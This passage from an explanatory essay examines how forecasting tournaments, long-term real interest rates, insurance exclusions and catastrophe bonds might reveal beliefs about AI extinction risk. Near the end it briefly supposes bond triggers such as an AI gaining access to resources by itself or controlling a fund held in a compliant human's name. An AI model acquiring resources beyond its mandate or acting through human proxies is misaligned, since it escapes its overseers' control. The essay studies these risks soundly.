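*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of a simpler design, in which an ordinary prediction market settles at its own final price, and calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were running late. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had expected the actual results to determine their payouts, so this accuracy is no evidence for the design. Srinivasan and colleagues intend their random closing and flat fees to avoid the problem, but they report no experiment and call for empirical tests.

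### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to collect careful forecasts of extinction ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*). They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers tried out bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*).

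| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | about 3% | 0.38% |

Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that he had previously put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%. He found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so far from his, and he considered bad incentives as one possible explanation.

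*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion. This is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where no outcome would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing the evidence like ideal reasoners. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement had more mundane explanations. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then, and another doubted that comment threads were adequate for the discussion. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters.

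Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. The Institute is testing this skill as an early sign of reliability, but the correlation could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In a group with a median of 1%, someone who believes 1% and assumes the others agree will predict them well, while someone who believes 30% and assumes the same will predict them badly, even if 30% is the right answer. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised them for this whether or not they were right about AI.

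The wording of the question may matter more than the incentives. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. A forecaster who has to answer in percentages may choose 1% because it is the smallest round number available, and a method that pays forecasters for agreeing with each other would reward everyone who chose 1% for that reason.

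### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
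|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts beat the superforecasters by 1.1 to 1.9 bits on each of the four results, measured as in the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Adding up these margins would exaggerate the difference, because all four results came from the same surprise about how fast AI would improve.

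The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts may have expected technology in general to move quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

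Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose extinction forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-term forecasters believe about extinction, not whether they are right, because nobody can score those beliefs. The near-term questions were also an odd test of the relevant skill, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. A simple rule that nothing would change, which would give extinction a probability of zero, did at least as well as individual forecasters.

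The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Institute is also collecting forecasts that it can check sooner. A copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki describes LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, and ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of language models with those of superforecasters and the public.

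### What a market price would add

In a real-money market on the Olympiad question, anyone who thought 2.3% was too low could have bought "yes" at that price and collected in 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, the same person would have earned more by predicting that the other team would say 2.3%. A market also lets well-informed outsiders join at any time and stake more when they are more confident, whereas a tournament median weights every participant equally.

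Markets lose their main advantage on questions about extinction, because people who bet "yes" can't collect if they are right. Manifold's price for AI wiping out humanity before 2030 was 7% in September 2024, more than twice the tournament experts' 3% for the whole period to 2100. Extinction can only be more likely over the longer period, so the two numbers can't both be right. But the gap is weak evidence that the traders knew something the experts had missed, because the long wait for a payout discouraged people from betting against extinction, which would have lowered the price.

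The tournament's medians don't have this distortion, but they don't reflect how high a minority's estimates are. In a panel of 89 people with a median of 3%, 40 of them could raise their estimates from 10% to 90% without changing the median.

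## What interest rates say about extinction risk

Unlike a tournament forecaster, who gives up very little by naming a high or low number, someone who buys a thirty-year government bond gives up spending money now to have it decades later. That makes little sense if she expects to be dead by then. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that long-term real interest rates would be high if people expected AI either to kill them or to make them rich. People who expected to die would save less, and so would people who expected to be rich, because they would have little need of savings. Lenders would then be scarce, which would push rates up.

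Long-term real interest rates were low in 2021 and 2022. The American thirty-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022, and the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-protected bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded from these rates that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

In 2008, Tyler Cowen cited thirty-year mortgage rates as evidence against predictions of catastrophe. The Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) introduced his readers to a new version of the argument, in an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. In November 2023, they expanded the essay into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, with more theory and much more data.

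### Impatience, danger and growth

Suppose a woman can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*. She is somewhat impatient, at a rate *ρ*. Humanity may also go extinct before she gets the money back, with hazard *h*. If her spending grows at a rate *g*, she will be richer next year, so an extra dollar will be worth less to her. How much less depends on *γ*, her dislike of uneven consumption. When *γ* is 1, being 1% richer makes an extra dollar worth about 1% less to her.

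Lending and spending are equally attractive when

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) = (1 + *ρ*) × (1 + *g*)^*γ*.

If the interest rate is lower than this, people prefer to spend, and borrowers have to offer more. For small numbers the equation is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who also proposed measuring belief by betting odds. Chow and colleagues count the hazard as part of impatience, but the rule is easier to follow with the hazard as a separate term.

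With impatience of 1%, *γ* of 1 and growth of 1.5%, the real interest rate is 2.5%. Adding an extinction risk of 5% a year raises it to 7.5% (7.9% using the exact equation). An economic boom can raise the rate by the same amount.

| What people expect | Hazard | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Danger | 5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| A boom | 0% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
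| Some of each | 2.5% | 4% | 7.5% |

A rate of 7.5% would not show which of the last three rows investors believed. A low rate seems more informative, because it looks like evidence against both extinction and very rapid growth. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as growth above 30% a year, which by the same formula implies a real rate of 31%. No real rate in their data exceeded 5%.

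Growth might not raise rates, though. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', a boom that raises everyone's spending equally gives nobody a reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, so that a rich person still has a good use for an extra dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions but point out that extinction risk would raise rates in either case.

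The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers interest rates, because people who fear being poor next year save more. With *γ* at 1, a 5% yearly chance of a collapse that halves everyone's spending lowers the real rate by about five percentage points, provided the government still honours its bonds. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it by about five. Investors who feared both equally would therefore lend at 2.5%, the same rate as if they feared neither, so a bond yield alone is not a reliable measure of existential risk in general.

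### How much danger would be visible

A long-term yield spreads the danger over the whole life of the bond. Take a bond that makes one payment in *T* years, and suppose investors put the probability at *P* that by then everyone will be either dead or too rich to care about the money. The payment is worth 1 − *P* times what it was worth to them before, which raises the yearly yield by about

−ln(1 − *P*) / *T*.

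| Probability of extinction or limitless wealth before the payment | Rise in a 10-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If every investor agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years, the twenty-year yield would rise by about half a percentage point. Nobody could detect that effect among movements as large as those of 2022, when the American thirty-year real rate rose from below zero in March to 1.6% in December for reasons that had little to do with AI.

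Bond yields are therefore useful mainly as evidence against forecasts of drastic change soon. Chow and colleagues say roughly this, and their firmest claim is that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They also put the forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra into their model and got real rates substantially above the actual ones. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 in her 2020 report and 2040 in a 2022 update. By the formula for *P*, a 50% chance by 2040 would have added up to 3.9 percentage points to an eighteen-year yield in 2022, an increase that would have been easy to see.

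### Do rates follow expected growth?

Central banks raise short-term interest rates to slow the economy, so a high short-term rate often comes before weak growth. Chow and colleagues therefore use rates at horizons of ten years or more. Where they can, they take real rates from the yields on inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and they avoid the usual method of estimating expected inflation from past inflation and subtracting it from the nominal rate.

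Their first exercise compares these yields with actual growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. The data start in 1999 for the United States, 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada and 1995 for Australia. Higher yields tended to precede faster growth, but there are few independent observations because the periods overlap heavily and the four economies tend to do well or badly together. The American data cover 24 years, enough for only two ten-year periods that don't overlap. The authors acknowledge that they judge the graphs in the essay by eye.

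The second exercise is better. It uses surveys in which professional forecasters in 89 countries predicted growth and inflation over the following ten years. It takes real interest rates from inflation-protected bonds for some countries, and for the rest it subtracts forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. It also subtracts an estimate of the risk of government default, based on the price of credit-default swaps. The table gives the rise in the real rate associated with each extra percentage point of expected growth, and the share of the variation in rates that expected growth accounts for.

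| Comparison | Inflation-protected bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 to 0.65 points (21% to 27% of the variation) | 0.19 points (1%) |
| Changes between one survey and the next | 0.50 to 0.99 points (2% to 6%) | 0.23 to 0.42 points (1%) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 points (3% to 10%) | 0.82 to 0.89 points (4% to 8%) |

Every estimate is positive, and the average across the comparisons of changes is 0.53. At 0.53, 30% growth would mean a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, still far outside anything on record. The data therefore support the claim that investors were not expecting explosive growth. Smaller movements in rates are weak evidence about expected growth, because it explains so little of why rates go up and down.

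According to the 2023 paper's abstract, higher expected growth causes higher real rates, but the paper does not finish the test, based on patent announcements, that was meant to separate cause from coincidence. The December 2024 abstract, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), repeats the causal claim. Other economists have found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), those studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both, and the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a positive relationship.

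### Do rates follow the fear of death?

The evidence on the other half of the argument is thin. When Chow and colleagues searched for studies linking real rates to existential risk, they found "essentially zero". They fall back on research about people who learned something about their own chances of living:

- When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on education.
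- In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people who were too gloomy about how long they would live, and those people put more money into crops and livestock.
- Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- American survey respondents who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after the researchers allowed for income and attitudes to risk.
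- In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

These studies make it plausible that people who expect shorter lives save less. But a farmer in Malawi who saves less doesn't affect world interest rates, and the people in these studies had medical facts about their own bodies, whereas the fear of AI rests on a disputed forecast about everyone. The closest evidence on a shared danger comes from Cold War surveys about nuclear war and saving. Harold Camping's followers, who were sure the world was about to end, turned down $500 in four weeks for $5 immediately, as the formula predicts, but there were far too few of them to move a bond market.

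People may also plan only for the futures in which planning helps, because their choices make no difference in the others. A pessimist who treats her pension this way will keep paying into it however likely she thinks extinction is. The formula prescribes giving less weight to the futures in which she survives as they become less likely, but many worried people seem not to do this.

### Why nobody gets rich by correcting the rate

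Suppose the true risk of extinction is 5% a year and a few investors know this, but bond prices don't reflect it. In an ordinary market, those investors could profit by correcting the price and would then have more money for future trades.

An investor who expects AI to bring extinction or limitless wealth can bet on rising real interest rates by shorting long-term inflation-protected bonds. If the thirty-year real yield rose from 2.75% to 5.75%, a bond with a single payment in thirty years would lose 58% of its price, and she would keep the difference. But the yield will rise only if other investors come to share her view while the markets are still open. She can't collect if extinction comes first, and she won't need the money if limitless wealth does. While she waits, she has to pay the bond's owner whatever interest and inflation adjustments the bond earns.

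An investor who expects extinction can sell her bonds and spend the proceeds without convincing anyone else. If she is right, this pushes the real interest rate towards its correct level, but only in proportion to her share of the world's wealth. If investors who own 5% of all wealth expect a 10% chance of extinction each year, and everybody else expects none, the real rate rises by about half a percentage point. The size of this effect doesn't depend on how good the minority's reasons are. Being right never makes them richer, so their influence can't grow as a good stock picker's does. It probably shrinks, because they are spending their savings.

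Someone who expects extinction could also borrow to spend, but lenders will want collateral, and she still has to repay if the world survives. Bryan Caplan described his 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky as mainly a bet on real interest rates. He was in effect one of the few lenders willing to make such a loan without collateral.

If this objection is right, the bond market pools opinions about extinction but can't give extra weight to the best-informed ones. A low rate then shows that most wealthy people don't expect to die soon, which a survey could also establish.

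### Who would have to move the rate

Chow and colleagues' essay gives two answers to people who think the market is wrong. One is to borrow at low interest rates and use the money at once, for example to fund AI safety work. This doesn't depend on persuading other investors, and Greg Colbourn gave this reason for passing Vasco Grilo's €10,000 to PauseAI. But borrowing to give money away affects the interest rate no more than borrowing to spend it on oneself. The strategy therefore answers the objection that pessimists have nothing to gain, but it doesn't explain how the price gets corrected.

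The other is to bet that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimate that if the market is wrong, there is "easily $1 trillion" to be made in US Treasury bonds alone. Ordinary savers don't have to think about AI for rates to respond to it. Chow and colleagues cite a model in which households are completely short-sighted and rates still respond, because professional investors look ahead for them. The gains from AI don't have to reach everybody either. Asset prices reflect something like an average of opinions weighted by wealth, so if only a small elite expected to become fabulously rich, their unwillingness to save would still have a large effect on rates.

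This is a good answer for growth. Companies that expect AI to be profitable borrow to build data centres, which drives up rates whether or not anyone saves less. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of around $27 billion and thinks such borrowing is probably raising rates already. A trader who expects such a boom can short bonds, profit when the borrowing pushes up rates, and still be alive to spend the money.

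Fear of extinction gives no one a reason to invest more, so it can raise interest rates only by making people save less. But the professionals who hold long-term bonds mostly manage other people's savings. A pension fund manager who privately expects extinction can't spend her members' pensions for them. She can sell the fund's bonds, but the sale pays off only if their price falls while the fund still exists, which requires other investors to share her fear. A low real rate is therefore decent evidence that markets don't expect an enormous boom soon, but much weaker evidence that they would have noticed a coming extinction.

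Like Cowen's put options, the professional's trade needs a period when investors are afraid and markets are open. Its one advantage over puts is that it suits someone who thinks AI will transform the world but can't decide whether it will enrich people or kill them. She should expect rates to rise either way, whereas her puts would be worthless in a boom. Halperin is also confident that investors look far enough ahead, and he considers the sell-off that followed the Substack scenario of February 2026 a remarkable sign of this.

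That scenario was about unemployment, though, and it moved share prices. In an early panic about AI, many investors would be more afraid of losing their jobs and savings than of dying, and people with that fear buy government bonds. Yields could easily fall during the period when the pessimist hoped to profit, in which case she would lose money on her trade despite being right about the danger.

### Bond yields around AI releases

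If the theory is right, the release of an impressive AI model should push yields up, because it gives investors evidence about how fast AI is advancing. Andrews and Farboodi tested this on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term Treasury bonds fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop was still there six weeks later. Inflation-protected yields fell too.

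Many other things move bond yields, and by 2025 releases were so frequent that the periods around them overlapped. Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. If releases made no difference, falls in yields as large as those within fifteen trading days either side of a release would occur about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With thirty trading days either side, the figure is 13%. A second test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the yield history backwards and forwards in time, gives 8% and 15% for the same two windows. The result holds when any one, two or three releases are left out, but the evidence is only suggestive.

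They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier or later at the time. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The drop in yields was concentrated around the releases where the date moved earlier.

The standard formula gives an odd explanation for the fall in yields after AI releases. With *γ* at 2, it implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or limitless wealth, by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by *γ*. It is hard to see why good news about AI would make investors expect slower growth or a lower risk of extinction. Thirty permanent falls of 0.098 points would also have lowered yields by nearly three percentage points, yet the thirty-year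 real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026. Either the effects wore off after the six weeks or something else raised yields by more than the releases lowered them.

Economists have offered several other explanations, all of which let investors be optimistic about AI while yields fall:

- **Who gains.** Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, as Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports. Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism: the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off.
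- **Rich savers.** If the gains go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, they will want more safe assets, and yields will fall.
- **Public debt.** The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances. Treasury bonds would then be safer, and investors would accept a lower yield on them.

How yields move also seems to depend on who can use the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) follows up an earlier version of the study by looking separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields rose around those releases and fell around the closed ones. Investors' fear of extinction could conceivably explain this, since nobody can recall a model that is already on thousands of computers, but so could the expectation that cheap, widely available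 AI will spread growth more evenly.

Andrews and Farboodi describe one way to narrow down the explanations, which is to compare the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day. Extinction makes both worthless to their owners, so a greater fear of it lowers both prices in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the ratio moves after a release, something other than expectations of extreme outcomes must have changed. But limitless wealth would also make both payments worthless, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish the best outcome from the worst. None of the rival explanations separates them either, and Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't support a choice among the explanations.

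### Yields in 2026

The American thirty-year real yield was 2.75% on 31 March 2026. Halperin, who gave that figure on the Mercatus Center's podcast, said it was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what it would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe. He thought growth of 30% or even 10% a year would certainly show up in interest rates, but growth of 5%, though astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect in them.

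Moderate fears of extinction are just as hard to infer from interest rates. If impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1 and ordinary growth is 1.5%, the formula accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the 2.75% yield. The remaining 0.25 points would fit a 7% chance of extinction or limitless wealth within thirty years. If impatience is zero, 1.25 points remain, which would fit a 31% chance. Nobody knows the world's average impatience to within a percentage point, so a 2.75% yield is compatible with almost any view of AI except a confident expectation that it will soon cause extinction or limitless wealth.

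Yields may also be high for more ordinary reasons. Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation. A Reuters columnist adds oil prices, which have worsened inflation, and cites a Barclays study forecasting that higher productivity and heavy investment will keep real rates up. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice that in 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Kirchner, in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, thinks expected gains from AI should be raising yields, and also cites Dallas Fed work on how AI borrowing adds to the long-term risk that bond investors bear.

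Share prices can help to distinguish roughly between these explanations. The economist Nouriel Roubini points out that yields and shares usually rise together when growth is strong, while inflation or worries about public finances can push yields up and shares down. Until mid-August 2026, American yields were rising as the S&P 500 reached new highs. Growing fear of extinction, on its own, would also have pushed yields up and shares down, so the rise in both is mild evidence against it. However, shares can hold their price if hopes of profit rise along with the fear.

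Liron Shapira, who defended the pessimists on share prices with his "doomer DCF", conceded to Cowen on interest rates. He was right that bond investors as a group don't expect what he expects. If everyone with savings gave extinction a 50% chance within thirty years, the thirty-year real yield would be about 2.3 points higher than without that fear, or close to 5% on assumptions that otherwise give 2.5%. But Shapira has never claimed that most investors agree with him. To give him a reason to change his mind, Cowen would have to show that investors who saw the danger would have moved the rate, and the few who see it can do little more than spend their own money.

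## Insurance and catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

An insurer asked to cover an AI disaster has to quote a price or refuse, whereas bond investors can trade without considering AI. Insurers also have long experience with rare, expensive events, so they are probably better placed than anyone else to price an AI catastrophe, if it can be priced. Several of the largest insurers have asked regulators for permission not to cover AI at all.

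### How an insurer sets a premium

Apart from its running costs, an insurer charges for three things. The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. The cost of capital is the return shareholders want on the money they set aside for a bad year. The margin for uncertainty protects the insurer in case it has underestimated the chance of a claim.

Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1-in-500 chance of a $300,000 fire this year. The expected loss is $600 per household. A typical year brings about 20 fires, and the chance of more than 40 is less than one in 10,000, so an insurer that can pay for 40 is fairly safe. Premiums of $600 cover the first 20 fires. Shareholders put up $6 million to cover the other 20, and if they want a return 5 percentage points a year above that of a safe bond, this adds $30 to each premium.

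If all the houses were instead in a valley below a dam that had a 1-in-500 chance of bursting and destroying every one of them, the expected loss would still be $600 per household, but the insurer would have to be able to pay $3 billion at once. The capital would then cost about $15,000 per household, raising the premium to about $15,600. Dividing that premium by the $300,000 of cover would give a 5.2% chance of a burst, when the true chance is 0.2%.

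The insurer would normally solve this problem by buying reinsurance from a company that covers dam failures, earthquakes and storms around the world, few of which happen in the same year. Losses from AI are harder to spread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one of them could cause losses in many countries and industries on the same day.

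Insurers cannot use their usual calculation to price extinction. There is no record of past losses from which to estimate the probability, and no one could ever compile one, because no one would survive the loss. All clients would suffer it at once, and their claims would exceed the total assets of the world's insurers. Like any other seller of an extinction contract, the insurer would also never have to pay, so no one could infer from its price how likely it thought extinction was.

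### Uninsurable does not mean unlikely

The September column in Hindustan Times complained of a lack of measurable probabilities, which for an insurer means a wide range of estimates. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover against an AI-caused blackout, and the insurer's advisers put the yearly chance anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $50 million a year. If the insurer bases its premium on the 5% estimate, a developer who believes the chance is 0.1% will go without cover. If it uses a figure in the middle, the developers who accept will tend to be those who know that their systems are riskier than average. Faced with these two outcomes, the insurer may well decide not to quote a price.

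An insurer would have just as much trouble setting a premium if the estimates ranged from 0.001% to 0.05%. It refuses cover because the range is so wide, so the refusal doesn't show whether the danger is large or small. Ordinary policies have long excluded war, for example, and that isn't evidence that wars are rare.

Trout and colleagues think insurers can make up for some of the missing loss records by testing the AI systems, much as cyber insurers can use simulated break-ins. They don't expect those records to help much anyway, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, and last year's claims came from much weaker systems.

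Tests work well for estimating how often an AI agent makes common mistakes. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a serious failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3% per run, provided the tests resemble real use. But a client that runs the agent a million times a year could still have nearly 3,000 failures, and the tests can't show whether one of those would be a disaster.

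### Exclusions and cover in 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data firm Verisk, writes standard policy forms that much of the American industry uses. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Verisk describes in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026):

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) from general liability cover if they arise from generative AI.
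- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a firm's products and finished work.

CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), uses short, broad wording to withdraw cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. If CG 40 47 takes the same approach, it would exclude harm from both a chatbot's bad medical advice and a plague designed with a chatbot's help.

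Insurers have also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* lists AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among them. For policies that protect directors and professionals, Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that would apply to practically any use of AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of their requests.

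An insurer's filing to adopt AI exclusions is weak evidence that it has decided to use them. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using them.

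The exclusions are also poor evidence that insurers fear a catastrophe, because lawsuits over issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination could be reason enough to exclude AI. Most AI lawsuits so far have been of this kind, and AIG told the Illinois regulator that it expected more claims over generative AI.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has fought the exclusions on its clients' behalf. Nick Studer, the head of its broking arm, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive as saying there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Studer doubts that AI has yet produced any danger that insurers have never considered, though he is open to the possibility.

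Insurers do not separately price most of the AI risk they bear. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of it falls under ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Only a few companies sell cover specifically for AI.

| Seller | Highest limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | $50 million | Errors by AI models |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million | AI companies, to protect their business customers |
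| Armilla | $25 million per organisation | Model errors, failures by agents, data leaks, property damage |
| Testudo | $9.25 million per client | Other people's claims over AI-generated output |

A Munich Re spokesman gave the first figure to the Wall Street Journal. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports the second as the start-up's own claim. The others come from statements by Armilla AI (2026) and Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo.

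These limits are small for the largest developers. EconoFact mentions a $1.5 billion settlement, thirty times the highest limit in the table, that Anthropic was reportedly paying partly from its own funds. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) notes that another source put the figure much lower. Testudo's chief executive says the big developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

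Low limits also make premiums a poor measure of disaster risk. A policy capped at $50 million costs the insurer $50 million whether the damage is $50 million or $50 billion, so its premium mostly reflects how often smaller losses occur. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they pool their records and agree on standards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would profit from such a market.

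### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond removes the danger that the insurer can't pay. Say a Florida insurer wants $100 million of protection against a severe hurricane. Investors pay $100 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets such as Treasury bills. Each year the investors receive the interest plus 8%, which the insurer pays as a premium. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, the insurer gets the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond expires.

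Because the money is already in the account, doubts about the seller don't affect the price, so long as Treasury bills keep their value. Investors won't knowingly accept an average loss greater than the extra interest they receive, so roughly

highest yearly probability = extra interest ÷ share of principal lost if triggered.

The Florida bond pays 8% interest, and a hurricane would cost the investors all their principal, so the interest is consistent with a hurricane probability of up to 8% (8% ÷ 100%). If a hurricane would cost them only half their principal, the same interest would be consistent with a probability of up to 16%.

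Investors' own estimate of the probability is usually well below this ceiling, because they also want to be paid for bearing the risk. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil cite market data suggesting that investors ask for the expected loss plus two to five times that amount. On that basis, 8% of extra interest implies a yearly probability of 1.3% to 2.7%.

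The ceiling also holds only for disasters after which investors would still care about losing their money. Suppose a bond has a 2% yearly chance of being triggered by a disaster that the investors survive. If they want only to break even, they will ask for about 2.04% in extra interest. If there is also a 10% yearly chance of extinction, which would meet the trigger too, they will ask for only about 2.27%, because extinction would ruin any other investment they might have made. The chance of the trigger being met is now 12%, but an observer who used the formula would put it at no more than 2.3%.

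### Reti and Weil's bond for AI

Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Reti runs a start-up that quantifies AI risk. They want the leading AI developers to sponsor catastrophe bonds and pay the premiums. Hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance would buy the bonds.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year, without explaining where the figure comes from, and add four to six times as much because the risk is new and hard to model. AI developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% a year in interest. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. They think regulation and wider participation could raise this to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Anyone who read the interest rate as the probability of a disaster would get a figure five to seven times the assumed 2%.

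They consider three kinds of trigger:

- A court award of damages is accurate, but victims and investors might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access by itself to resources above a set amount, allows quick payment but is hard to specify.
- A total for AI-related losses across the whole industry avoids arguments over whose system was to blame, but gives each developer less reason to be careful.

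A contract could combine the triggers, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who should get it. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers proposal thought it was "a little hand wavy" about triggers, which are probably the hardest part. For example, an AI might control a fund held in the name of a human who follows its instructions. Someone would also have to decide which losses to blame on AI.

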